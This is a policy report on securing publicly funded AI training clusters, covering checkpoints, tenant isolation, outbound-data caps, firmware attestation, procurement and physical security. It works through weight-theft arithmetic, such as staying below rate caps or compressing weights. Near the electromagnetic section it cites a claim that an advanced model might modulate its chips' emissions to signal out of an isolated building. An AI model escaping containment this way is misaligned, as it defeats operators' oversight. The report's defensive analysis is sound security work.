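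Ordinary office systems make people log in again after a period of inactivity. On a supercomputer this can interrupt a long debugging session or a large download, so operators often set the interval to infinity, as Guo and colleagues note. Their paper suggests compensating measures, such as a screen lock on the user's own computer. This is reasonable for an astronomer, but on a cluster with valuable model weights, an attacker who takes over an open session may keep it for days. The operator could allow long sessions for ordinary work and require a fresh login before anyone opens a restricted checkpoint.

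Many people use a login machine at once, and Guo and colleagues warn in their 2024 guide that users can see the commands others type. File names, sizes and dates can also reveal sensitive information. Researchers who work with patient records should therefore keep patients' names out of commands and file names, as well as encrypting the records.

She then moves the records in through a data transfer node. Many clusters do not put this node behind an ordinary firewall because it would slow large transfers. The draft overlay lets operators inspect a copy of the traffic while the original continues at full speed. But by the time they find a problem, the data has already arrived or left.

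A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can show whether the records changed in transit, but it would still match if they were wrong to begin with, for instance because someone had altered them at the hospital. Software can also be compromised before a researcher downloads it. In December 2022, attackers slipped a malicious component called torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, so a researcher could have installed it while following the normal instructions.

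### Scheduling and administration

The researcher now submits her job. The scheduler checks that she has enough allocated time, chooses the nodes and starts the job on her behalf. It needs extensive rights to do this for every user, so an attacker who controls it can act as any of them.

Administrator rights, known as root, are even more dangerous. Guo and colleagues point out that on some clusters, root on one compute node is equivalent to root on all of them, because the machines trust one another. On such a cluster, a flaw that lets a student become root on a single node could expose every project.

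The Foundation for American Innovation says the management network can multiply the damage from an intrusion. Administrators use this network to control a small separate computer inside each server, which can restart the server and change its firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. An intruder on the network could therefore alter thousands of servers at once. The foundation wants operators to isolate the network and treat it as "Tier-0", the most sensitive class.

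Under the draft overlay, administrators should reach the management zone by an approved route that does not overlap with the users' routes. They should also use separate, ordinary accounts for their own research, so that a faulty research program does not run with root privileges. The 2024 guide adds that the database of settings for the whole cluster is often open to even fewer users than the rest of the zone.

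None of these measures stops an administrator who decides to steal something. Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. A public programme could also require a second person's approval before anyone copies model weights out of restricted storage. This would add little work if such copies are rare.

### Training

Once the job starts, the cluster runs code that the researcher wrote. A bank can keep a list of approved programs and block everything else. The draft overlay acknowledges that such a list may be impractical on a research machine because users constantly change their programs. It calls for users to run their code without special privileges and recommends that operators separate projects from one another. These measures limit the damage a bad program can do but do not prevent it from running.

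The nodes also have to exchange data at every training step. For speed, one node can write directly into another's memory, which may bypass the operating system and its security checks. Encryption inside the cluster may be impractical, so the draft overlay permits a private network with no route to the outside instead. An intruder who reaches that network might be able to read or change the data that passes between accelerators. A private network is adequate for a model that the researcher will publish, but protecting a frontier model this way depends heavily on keeping every intruder out.

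Errors can also come from the hardware. A defective chip sometimes returns a wrong answer without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. This could look much like sabotage to a researcher, since both make the model worse for no visible reason. Testing chips before use and repeating some calculations on other chips help catch the fault. If the same error recurs on one chip across jobs, that chip is the likely cause.

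### Datasets and checkpoints

Existing controls are poorly suited to checkpoints. The draft overlay limits its integrity control to system software because regularly checking an entire file system would take too long. The control excludes information that users manage, so it does not cover checkpoints. Clusters also designate some storage as temporary and do not back it up, and a busy training job may well write its checkpoints there.

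The Foundation for American Innovation found that common standards do not define model weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, so an operator can comply with a standard without listing them. The foundation recommends that operators treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strict access and integrity controls.

For the hospital researcher's job, protection could work as follows:

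1. The training program saves a checkpoint and computes its hash.
2. The cluster stores the hash in the management zone, where her account cannot change it.
3. The storage system makes the checkpoint read-only and encrypts it with a key for her project alone.
4. Before training resumes, the program computes the hash again and stops if the two differ.

The separate location in step 2 is essential because an attacker who changed the checkpoint could also replace a hash stored beside it. Step 3 draws on the 2024 guide, in which Guo and colleagues note that with user-level or group-level encryption, even an administrator cannot read the files without the key. The administrator might still read the weights from memory during training. Confidential computing, covered in the next section, addresses that problem.

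The operator also has to decide how many checkpoints to keep. Saving hourly during a 30-day run produces 720 copies of the model, and a thief needs to steal only one. Keeping only the latest copy would also be a mistake, because the engineers would have no clean version to restore if someone had poisoned the run a week earlier. A compromise is to keep the last few checkpoints and one from each week, move the weekly ones to more restricted storage and delete the rest.

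### Isolation between tenants

A hospital researcher may share a cluster with students, companies and visiting scientists. When her computing job ends, some patient data or model weights may remain in an accelerator's memory, where the next user could read them.

SC-4, the control on information in shared system resources, requires an organisation to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared parts of a system. For the computing zone, the draft overlay adds that operators should clear user data from an accelerator before assigning it to another user. Practical steps in the 2024 guide include resetting the accelerators, restarting the node, validating firmware and checking that important files have not changed.

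Restarting and checking a node after each job takes up a larger share of its time when jobs are short. If the restart and checks take five minutes, they use a third of the node's time when jobs last ten minutes, but only about 0.05% when jobs last a week. A cluster can therefore restart nodes after long or sensitive jobs and use a quicker reset after short student jobs.

Clearing memory between jobs does not protect users who share a machine at the same time. Guo and Tomlinson report that AI data centres may divide one accelerator among several tenants to use it more fully. A malicious tenant could try to break out of the software that confines its job, or use a side channel to infer what another tenant is doing from signs such as timing. Poor isolation can also damage a model as well as leak it. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which repeated access to a GPU's memory altered data stored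 nearby and made a model much less accurate.

The safest arrangement short of a separate cluster is to give each sensitive job whole nodes. This can waste a lot of hardware. If a node has eight accelerators and a project needs one, the other seven sit idle. The hospital researcher's project justifies the waste better than a student's does, because a breach would harm patients who never agreed to take the risk.

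Giving a project whole nodes does not help much if every node uses the same file system and trusts the others. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine able to connect to the file system has complete control over the data stored there. A sensitive project should therefore have separate storage or at least its own encryption keys.

Guo and Tomlinson call a further difficulty a three-way "Trust Dilemma". If the hospital used a company's proprietary model on the university's cluster, the hospital would want to hide its records from the company and the university. The company would want to hide its weights from the other two. The university would want to know that neither had brought in malicious code. The more the hospital and the company hide, the harder it is for the university to inspect what they run, so the three need to agree in advance on what the university may see.

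### What monitoring costs

Most security tools inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a site, but the Foundation for American Innovation observes that most of the traffic in a training cluster stays inside. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators, each with a link of 400 gigabits a second, could exchange 400,000 gigabits a second internally, or 40,000 times the capacity of a 10-gigabit outside connection.

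Inline inspection, in which a device reads each message before passing it on, would be unworkable at that scale. It would also add delay, and in most large training runs the accelerators have to wait for one another, so one slow link can hold up the rest. The foundation reports that the networks between accelerators have no inspection points.

The foundation studied data centres built to train frontier models, each with one owner and one tenant. A university cluster usually has less internal traffic, which may make monitoring it easier, but many more users, so its tenants need more attention.

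When a job runs on thousands of nodes, each node may log the same event, and the logs can slow the system or fill the disks. The draft overlay lets operators remove duplicates and reduce logging where the risk is tolerable. It gives logging in the management zone the highest priority, followed by the access zone and then the computing and storage zones.

The overlay's order makes sense for ordinary science, but a thief would find the weights in the storage zone. An agency could keep that order with one exception, logging every read of a restricted checkpoint. Training programs write checkpoints often but read them occasionally, so the extra logs should be small.

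The draft overlay suggests that if a thousand nodes are identical, scanning one for software vulnerabilities may be enough. That scan would miss a change an attacker had made to one of the other nodes, so the operator must also check regularly that every node still has the approved settings.

Patches are harder to postpone safely. A training run may last longer than an organisation's policy allows for fixing a flaw, and the draft overlay says only that this needs special handling. The operator can still patch in time by saving a checkpoint, installing the patch and resuming the run.

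At the Institute for Progress estimate of $11,250 a year per chip, cited in the previous section, a four-hour stop on a cluster of 10,000 chips would waste roughly $51,000 of hardware time. A monitoring tool that slowed the same cluster by 2% would cost about $2.25 million a year. That may be a small expense for a company protecting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a public programme would lose the work of 200 accelerators, partly to protect models that researchers intend to publish. The 2024 guide sensibly recommends measuring a tool's effect on speed before deciding whether to accept it.

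### Limits on outgoing data

An operator can make theft slower without inspecting anything, by capping the speed at which data leaves the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson mention such limits as an option for some high-security AI data centres but do not recommend a speed. The arithmetic is simple:

t = S / B

where t is the time a copy takes, S the size of the file and B the speed of the connection. Two terabytes of weights are 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 10 gigabits a second they leave in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At one megabyte a second they take two million seconds, or about 23 days.

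A thief who needs only 27 minutes could finish copying before anyone had read the first alert, but if the copy takes 23 days, security staff have a fair chance of noticing and can then cut the connection before it is complete. The cap also works when the thief encrypts the stolen data, because it depends only on volume.

Limiting the rate of outbound data protects small models less well. At one megabyte a second, an attacker could copy out the hospital researcher's 140-gigabyte model in about 39 hours.

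Compression shortens the time further. If a thief stored each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, two terabytes would shrink to 500 gigabytes, which would take under six days. The stolen model would usually be somewhat worse but still useful. An operator should therefore base the cap on the smallest useful copy of the model and not on the size of the original file:

B = S(smallest useful copy) / T(time needed to detect a theft)

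If the smallest copy is 500 gigabytes and the staff need 30 days to detect a leak, the cap is about 0.19 megabytes a second, or about 17 gigabytes a day shared by everyone at the facility.

A patient thief can also stay well below the cap so that the traffic looks normal. At 0.1 megabytes per second, the compressed copy would take 58 days to transfer, and the cap would not stop the theft unless someone noticed it.

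The limit must also apply to the whole site. If each account had its own allowance of one megabyte a second, a thief with 50 stolen accounts could remove the full two terabytes in about 11 hours. A network limit also does not stop someone from physically removing a disk drive.

Some theft requires very little data. In a distillation attack, the attacker sends a model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. A billion tokens of text take up roughly four gigabytes, which would pass through a cap of one megabyte per second in about an hour. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging questions and answers to detect distillation.

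A bandwidth cap can severely hamper legitimate users. A climate group with 50 terabytes of results could download them in about 11 hours at 10 gigabits a second, but would need 19 months under a cap of one megabyte a second, even with the whole connection to itself. If 100 users shared the capped connection equally, each would need more than five months to download a 140-gigabyte model. Collaborators at other universities would have to work on the cluster itself or do without the data.

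A facility-wide cap on outbound data therefore makes little sense for open research. It is better suited to a site that only runs finished models, since one megabyte per second is enough to send about 250,000 tokens of text each second. A mixed facility could keep restricted weights in a separate area with a slow outbound connection and give everyone else a fast one. The operator would have to prevent users from moving restricted weights into the open area, or the cap would be useless. Large legitimate exports could leave on encrypted drives after two people had approved them, much as the draft SL5 standard proposes.

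### Comparison with the European specification

ETSI, a European standards body, has published TS 104 033, a specification that covers many of the same topics. ETSI (2026) announced it on 2 June as a security baseline for platforms that train and run AI models. The specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The table compares both with the adjustments in NIST's draft overlay. The original controls in NIST's moderate baseline still apply beneath those adjustments.

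| Subject | ETSI | Guo and colleagues, draft overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Remote administration | Shall prohibit remote access to accounts with root privilege | Administrators use an approved route, separate from users' routes |
| Data in transit | Shall protect data moving to and from the platform; should protect the link between processor and accelerator | External connections need encryption; a private network may replace it inside |
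| Stored models and datasets | Shall keep them confidential; each tenant should manage its own keys | Protection may vary between storage systems, depending on speed and risk |
| Integrity of models | Should verify models and datasets before use | Integrity control covers system software, not users' files |
| Logs | Shall record events about AI assets; should make records unalterable | Most detail in the management zone, less in computing and storage |
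| Shared accelerators | Shall separate tenants and enforce quotas; should do so in hardware | Operators clear user data before reassigning an accelerator |
| Intrusion and anomalies | Should detect attacks and unusual activity, and respond | Monitoring must cope with large data flows without harming performance |
| Interrupted training | Shall detect faults in chips, servers and networks, and resume training | Configuration and critical project data get priority for backup; temporary storage gets none |

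The greatest difference is that ETSI lists models and datasets among the things to protect. The Foundation for American Innovation found that common standards don't do this. ETSI also covers tenants who share an accelerator at the same time, whereas the draft overlay's addition to SC-4 covers only users who follow one another. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* also describes a "Model Bill of Materials" service, which keeps a verifiable record of how developers built and trained a model. This record could help investigators work out when someone tampered with a training run.

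NIST's overlay fits research clusters better in other ways. ETSI's ban on remote root access could cause trouble at a large supercomputer, where administrators manage thousands of nodes remotely. The draft overlay allows them to schedule maintenance jobs with root privileges. It also explains where a strict rule would slow or stop a job. ETSI's requirements are often broad. An auditor could check whether a platform encrypts stored weights, but would struggle to decide whether it had "assured" their confidentiality against a particular attacker.

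ETSI's specification does not bind American agencies, but an agency could keep NIST's overlay as its base and write ETSI's requirements on shared accelerators, asset logs and interrupted training into its contracts. It would need to add measurable terms, such as how soon an operator must clear an accelerator and how much training progress may be lost in a failure.

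## Hardware, suppliers and the physical site

The controls in the previous section can fail if a server runs firmware its administrators did not approve, or if someone can walk in and unplug a drive or shut off the cooling. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson discusses threats to firmware but leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a parallel initiative.

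The public part of that initiative is mostly a workshop so far. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) announced an online event for 22 and 23 July, organised with the Pentagon's supercomputing programme. The agenda (NIST, 2026) included a breakout session on facilities, another on supply chains, and a talk on "AI705", which adapts the intelligence community's building rules (ICD 705) to AI data centres. An agenda doesn't give agencies wording they can put in a contract, so they have to turn to NIST's general control catalogue, which covers physical protection and suppliers for any kind of system, or, for the highest level of security, to the draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues.

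### How a server proves its state

Accelerators, network cards and storage controllers all have their own firmware. Malicious firmware runs beneath the operating system, where most security tools can't detect it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that it can survive reinstalling the system or replacing the disk, so a university that wipes a suspect server may not remove the intruder.

Attestation is a way to check. It depends on a root of trust, a small hardware component that nobody can alter after manufacture and that holds a secret key. A typical check works like this:

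1. When the server powers on, the root of trust computes the hash of the first piece of firmware before that firmware runs.
2. Each piece of firmware measures the next one in the same way before starting it. The server adds every measurement to a protected register.
3. A verifier, which is a separate machine in the management zone, sends the server a random number.
4. The root of trust signs the register's contents and the random number with its secret key.
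5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the register with an approved result, called a reference value. If they match, the scheduler may send jobs to the server.

The register in step 2 can't simply be overwritten. It changes only by the rule

R(new) = H(R(old) ‖ m)

where m is the latest measurement, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Every result depends on all the earlier ones, so malicious firmware that starts late in the sequence has no practical way to bring the register back to the approved value. The random number stops an attacker from replaying a good answer recorded last week.

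A related technique, secure boot, prevents a server from starting firmware that lacks a valid signature. ETSI's specification supports it, according to Help Net Security. The advantage of attestation is that someone outside the server can see the result. The hospital researcher from the previous section could keep her patient records encrypted and have the hospital release the key only to servers that pass attestation. Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators to check one another before exchanging data, without relying on the servers that house them.

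### Where the proof fails

A match shows only that the server is running approved firmware. If an attacker breaks into a supplier's build system and adds a backdoor before the supplier signs the release, the supplier will publish the fingerprint of the backdoored version, and every server running it will pass. Approved firmware with an accidental flaw will also pass. An attacker who can reinstall an old approved version could reopen a flaw that the supplier has since fixed, so operators have to withdraw old reference values as well as add new ones.

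Tampering with hardware may leave no trace in the measurements. IAPS, drawing on interviews and other input from 21 experts, counts this among the neglected threats and includes cables, cooling and power equipment altered before installation. Public evidence of such attacks is weak compared with the level of concern. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee 2025), a New America report, lists a 2018 attack through the server maker Supermicro. The best-known account of that case is a Bloomberg story about tiny spy chips, and Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it. Attacks through software, such as the PyTorch incident, are much better documented. A public programme with a limited budget should probably secure its firmware updates before paying for X-ray inspection of circuit boards.

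A more immediate weakness is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that administrators use to control each server. It runs independently of the server's operating system and can control how the server boots. Guo and Tomlinson summarise research that found leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that gave full remote access, memory flaws, and ways to move from the BMC into the server. If attestation doesn't measure the BMC's firmware, an intruder in the BMC can wait until the server has passed its check and then interfere. Operators should therefore attest the BMC separately and repeat the check regularly while servers are running.

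Missing reference values are perhaps a more common problem. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 accelerators, eight to a server, and each server also has eight network cards, one BMC and one set of start-up firmware. That makes 18 pieces of firmware on each of 1,250 servers, or 22,500 in all. If the network card maker issues an update without publishing the new values, all 10,000 cards will fail the check at once. The operator can shut the cluster, switch off the check, or record the cards' current values as approved. The last option will catch later changes but not a card that was already compromised when it arrived. Few operators will shut a cluster because reference values are missing, so the practical remedy is to make suppliers deliver them with every update.

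### Confidential computing on accelerators

During training, confidential computing keeps weights and records in a protected area of the server's hardware that neither the operating system nor the operator's administrators can read. In the researcher's case, the hospital checks the attestation and then sends its key to the protected area. The records are decrypted only there, and the training program encrypts each checkpoint before it leaves.

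This protects the data from the operator but not from the code processing it, so a malicious library inside the protected area could read every patient record. The operator can still delete checkpoints or cut the power. Even if the hardware worked as intended, the finished model may reproduce parts of the records after it leaves the protected area.

Thiergart and colleagues report that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the accelerator as well. Commercial suppliers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, which therefore don't cover tampering by a technician who is alone in the machine room.

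Thiergart and colleagues describe a subtler gap, the composition attack, in which someone combines several permitted operations to get data out. Copying a block of memory and returning a result to the user are each harmless, but together they might let someone extract model weights. The researchers see promise in two remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the main processor out of the trusted hardware and attests the sequence of tasks. The other is to allow only pre-checked bundles of operations, which doesn't need the chip maker's help but makes the software harder to write.

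The cost in speed depends largely on how often data has to cross the protected boundary, because the hardware encrypts it on the way out and decrypts it on the way in. A job that loads a model once and then computes for hours pays this price rarely. Training on many servers may pay it at every step. A single advertised percentage is therefore a poor basis for a specification. An agency should have the supplier run one of its own training jobs with the protection on and off, and calculate

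overhead = T(on) / T(off) − 1

where T is the time the job takes. A job that goes from 100 hours to 104 has an overhead of 4%, which would cost a 10,000-chip cluster about $4.5 million a year at the Institute for Progress estimate.

That could be worthwhile for patient records, where the likely danger is a curious administrator or a stolen administrator password. It is unnecessary for a student who will publish her model's weights. It would need the physical protections described below to guard against an intelligence service that can get someone into the building.

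### What to write into a purchase contract

Many of these weaknesses are much easier to deal with before purchase than after. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for private developers, recommends contract terms on origin, ownership, bills of materials and authenticated updates, along with rights to audit, test, substitute and terminate. The table adapts these to a public cluster and adds terms on attestation, repair and disposal.

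| Subject | What the supplier should agree to | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Say where each critical component and its firmware are designed, made, programmed and serviced, and who owns each maker | A server assembled in the United States may contain parts from a hostile state |
| Software bill of materials | Provide a list of every software and firmware component, with versions, and update it at each release | The operator can't tell which machines contain a newly discovered flaw |
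| Firmware | Provide signed security updates and reference values for a fixed number of years, and let the operator test an update before installing it | Unpatched controllers and failed attestation |
| Barred suppliers | Use no parts from named companies, at any tier of subcontractor, and replace any that turn up | A banned part arrives inside another company's product |
| Repair | Leave storage drives on site, and keep technicians' remote access switched off except during an approved repair | Data leaves with a broken part, or an intruder enters through the repair channel |
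| Disposal | Allow the operator to erase or destroy anything that can hold data, without losing a warranty or deposit | Weights turn up on the second-hand market |

A bill of materials helps find known flaws quickly, but it won't reveal a backdoor that the supplier doesn't know about. It also goes out of date with the next update, so the clause has to cover every release, not just the initial delivery.

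Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. It also bars spending federal grant money on that equipment, so it can apply to a university cluster that FISMA does not cover. For power equipment, WilmerHale points developers to Executive Order 14421 on the bulk power system. The order exempts local distribution facilities. Whether it covers a particular transformer depends on the equipment, its foreign connections and decisions by the Department of Energy.

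A ban on all Chinese parts would be much harder to meet. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report, says that American technology companies regularly buy circuit boards, optical transceivers (which connect servers by fibre) and liquid cooling equipment from Chinese manufacturers. IAPS recommends that governments first map these dependencies and then move the supply chains. That order makes sense, because an agency that banned the parts immediately might find no supplier able to deliver a cluster. In the meantime, a programme could apply stricter origin rules to parts that run firmware or carry unencrypted data than to parts such as pipes.

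Hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily, so repair deserves more attention than it usually gets. A broken accelerator can normally go back to the maker, because its main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. A storage drive keeps its data for years but is cheap by comparison, so keeping or shredding every failed drive is an easy rule to follow. Replacement parts should pass attestation before they join the cluster, because a spare from a warehouse has had as many chances to pick up bad firmware as the original.

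### A small buyer and a few large sellers

These terms are hard to get. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that only a few companies make the key AI hardware, which leaves buyers with little leverage. Even if NSF could spend its whole $35 million award for the NAIRR operations centre on hardware, the order would equal about 0.05% of the roughly $70 billion that Brookfield's plans imply for equipment at Paducah. An accelerator maker with a full order book has little reason to change its contract for a customer of that size.

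Thiergart and colleagues stress that engineers must build features such as device-controlled memory isolation into the silicon before they finalise the design, so buyers have to make the case for them years in advance. An agency can't add such features to the accelerators it orders this year, even if it offers to pay more. Thiergart and colleagues also recommend using several suppliers where feasible, but a research group whose software runs on one maker's chips can't easily switch.

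Public buyers have some options. Agencies could agree on one set of terms and buy together, which would spare suppliers a separate negotiation with every university. They could press hardest on the companies that assemble servers and cooling systems, where there may be more competition than among accelerator makers. On federal land, the Department of Energy could put hardware requirements into the lease, which would give those requirements the bargaining power of the developer's $70 billion order. This is probably the strongest option, but it works only if the department settles the terms before the developer places the order.

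A buyer can also test what it receives. Thiergart and colleagues call for tests on a sample of accelerators before acceptance, to confirm that memory isolation keeps the server out, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A sample is good at revealing faults common to a whole delivery. It is much worse at finding a few altered chips. If a share p of a large delivery is bad and the buyer tests n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one is

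P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips have been altered, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. If an attacker has altered only one chip in 10,000, a sample of 300 has just a 3% chance of including it. Sampling can confirm that the maker delivered the promised features but offers little protection against a targeted attack.

### Who can reach the machines

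Someone with physical access to a rack can undermine most of the protections above by removing a drive, attaching a device to a cable or replacing a network card. An ordinary research cluster needs a locked room, locked racks, badge records of who enters, cameras, and an escort for visiting technicians. These measures are cheap, and commercial sites generally have them already.

According to the American Security Project, private data centres have no federal minimum standards for physical security or for background checks on workers. Federal systems in commercial clouds must meet FedRAMP's physical security rules. The think tank wants the government to designate AI data centres as the 17th critical infrastructure sector, under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and to set baselines for their physical security. Designation was still a proposal in August, when *The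 push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered another report calling for it.

In the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, every room with a network path to protected information is a Red Zone, a continuous enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling with sound insulation and no windows except where safety codes require them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocked doors that stops one person from following another in. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the sensitive material is in approved containers, and within five if it isn't. A hall of running servers presumably falls under the five-minute rule, so the guards would have to be on site.

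Every cooling pipe and power cable has to pass through the enclosure without weakening it. An AI hall has many of both, so a university would find it very hard to convert an existing machine room.

### Power and cooling

A training cluster without cooling has to shut down quickly or risk damage. Operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment, controls the pumps, chillers and switchgear. These computers often stay in service for decades, and many suppliers expect to access them over the internet. WilmerHale cites an attack in October 2026 on refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, which raised temperatures until the affected shops had to throw food away. A similar attack on a data centre could destroy accelerators.

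The basic protections suit every level. The operator should put power, cooling, building controls and computing on separate networks, so that someone with a student's stolen password can't reach the chillers. Remote access for suppliers should be off by default. When a supplier needs it, WilmerHale recommends requiring strong multi-factor login, approval, a time limit and a log. It also advises operators to test whether the site can run safely with no outside connection, and to look for backup systems that share a supplier, firmware or control path. A single faulty update could stop two cooling loops that share firmware.

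Some threats to a data centre come from outside the site, such as attacks on its water supply. In 2023 Iranian hackers forced part of the water system at Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, into manual operation by compromising a common type of industrial controller. The American Security Project notes that large data centres can draw up to five million gallons of water a day, often from small utilities with few technical staff. A programme can't secure the local water utility, but it can ask how long the site would run without the utility's water.

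An attacker who controls a scheduler could also start or stop many jobs at once and make a site's electricity demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, which the American Security Project says could set off failures across connected networks. At Paducah, a swing of that size would take only about 8% of the planned computing capacity. Limiting how fast the site's total load can change would help, provided the limit is enforced by equipment the scheduler can't control.

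In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. In the United States, the American Security Project considers domestic attackers more likely than foreign states, and reports that some have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment. It is sensible for any large site to build walls around its generators and cooling units or place them farther from the fence.

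Full duplication is harder to justify. The think tank describes a "fault-tolerant" design that duplicates power, cooling and the AI hardware. That may be right for a model that a hospital or air base depends on from minute to minute. But a research training run can resume from its last checkpoint, and a second set of accelerators would be far more useful running other users' jobs.

### Electromagnetic leakage

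The faint radio signals that a working chip gives off change with the calculation it is running, and its power draw also changes slightly. Lee describes attackers who measure electromagnetic fields, fan power or the sound of a processor to learn what it is doing. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, although the designs are secret and outside researchers have trouble testing them.

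Such leaks are usually too slow to extract large files, but they can expose small secrets. At ten bits a second, an attacker would need 26 seconds to extract a 256-bit encryption key and about 3,500 years to extract the hospital researcher's 140-gigabyte model. The realistic danger is that someone captures a key this way and uses it to decrypt files stolen by another route.

Thiergart and colleagues call for shielding around the whole Red Zone, filtered power and no wireless devices. For racks that handle the most sensitive models they add shielded enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. Decibels are logarithmic, so this reduces a signal's power by a factor of

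10^(100/10) = 10¹⁰

or ten billion. In open air a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so the reduction shortens an eavesdropper's range by a factor of 100,000. A receiver that worked from a kilometre away would, very roughly, have to be within a centimetre.

The Foundation for American Innovation finds that current data centre standards rarely require adequate controls on hardware emissions outside classified sites. For nearly all publicly funded computing, that is the right choice. A criminal who wants to steal a university's model will try passwords long before radio receivers, and the money would be better spent on patching BMCs. Shielding belongs at SL5, where the attacker has already run out of easier methods. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might vary its own chips' emissions to send messages out of an isolated building, which is another reason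 for shielding at that level. Even ten bits a second would be enough for a short message.

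## Deciding who may use the machines

A public programme exists to share its machines, so it must issue many accounts. For each account, it must decide who may use it, for which project, and when to close it. These decisions matter because a locked data hall and attested firmware don't stop someone with a valid account from misusing the machines.

The hospital researcher from the earlier sections may well need more accelerators than her university owns. She could apply to NAIRR, the shared research resource that NSF coordinates, or go directly to a national laboratory such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee, whose Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) runs the Frontier supercomputer.

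### Winning an allocation

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) sets out the pilot's rules as they stood in January. To receive an allocation, which is a fixed amount of machine time, a project must have an AI component, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States. Only a few of the machines are restricted to US citizens. Eligible organisations are universities, nonprofits, public bodies, and startups and small businesses with federal grants, according to *NAIRR Program*, a page from Argonne National Laboratory's computing centre (ALCF).

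NAIRR will not consider a request from a personal email address. Applicants also log in with an ORCID iD, a researcher's identification number, according to PSC's *NAIRR FAQ*. Anyone can register for an ORCID iD in minutes, so a university email address is stronger evidence of identity, but a stolen university password would let someone else pass this check.

The proposal is at most three pages long. It names every team member, including students, and discloses any health data or export-controlled code. At least two reviewers judge it on six criteria: fit with the programme's focus areas, readiness, feasibility, need, the team's experience and the amount of computing requested. None of the criteria covers the harm the finished model could do, so a dangerous project with a good plan could score better than a harmless one with a poor plan.

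A committee with a representative from every resource provider then matches the approved projects to machines. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the companies. Researchers should have an answer within three months and access one to three weeks later. They must use their allocation within 12 months and make the results openly available. Those who only want to test their code can use a short form to request one machine for up to three months, with a decision in two weeks.

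NSF requires the new operations centre to submit a plan for taking over allocations within a year of its award. That would be a good time to add a question about dangerous capabilities, which most applicants could answer in one line.

Oak Ridge has two large annual competitions and a smaller programme that takes applications all year. According to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*, a typical award in the smaller programme is 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours on Frontier. An award of 20,000 node-hours would be enough to use all 9,408 nodes for about two hours, or 100 nodes for just over eight days.

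Oak Ridge's export control office also examines each project for sensitive or proprietary data, which NAIRR's scientific review does not do. If the office finds any, the security team arranges a call with the lead researcher to discuss how to protect it.

### Getting, keeping and losing an account

Each member of an approved project must apply separately for a login. The lead researcher approves each application, and the member's institution must have signed a user agreement. For the main systems, Oak Ridge issues a small device that generates one-time codes. Staff can confirm by video appointment that the right person holds it (OLCF, *Documents and Forms*), which is much better evidence of identity than an email address.

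OLCF's users agree not to bring in classified information or do any work on designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They also agree not to use malicious software or unlicensed programs, and to use the machines only for the approved project. They may not put personal data on the ordinary research systems. These rules are strict, but they depend heavily on the honesty and judgement of lead researchers, who are responsible for knowing whether their projects produce anything forbidden. It is unclear whether the ban on weapons design covers a general biology model that someone else could later use to design a weapon.

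Users give up almost all their privacy. The laboratory may monitor everything they do and read any file or message without notice, and it keeps that right for three years after their access ends.

Oak Ridge disables an account after six months without use, and all users must reapply every year. Projects that owe quarterly reports lose the right to submit jobs when a report is one month late. If the report is three months late, everyone on the project loses login access. When a project ends, its members have 30 days to retrieve their files, and the laboratory deletes what is left after 90 days. For sensitive projects, all data must be gone within 30 days.

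A postdoc who leaves for another job can keep logging in until the annual renewal if nobody tells the laboratory. On projects with regulated data, the lead researcher must report staff changes, but people forget. A programme could require universities to send an automatic notice when someone leaves, so that the account closes the same day.

### The secure track for sensitive data

The NAIRR pilot has a separate track, NAIRR Secure, for research that needs privacy protection. The Department of Energy leads it with the National Institutes of Health. To support the track, DOE postponed the shutdown of Oak Ridge's Summit supercomputer, which had been planned for the end of 2023. OpenMined's *One Year In* describes a project that used the track to develop models that automate the writing of cancer reports within the limits of HIPAA, the health privacy law.

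Oak Ridge has since dismantled Summit, and OLCF's *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade* (2025) reports that a cabinet from Summit's old storage system now serves the laboratory's secure enclave. Dahan and colleagues' January list of government-supported resources includes one specialised secure environment, for statistical analysis of federal data. The hospital researcher would need to ask whether any available secure machine can fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights.

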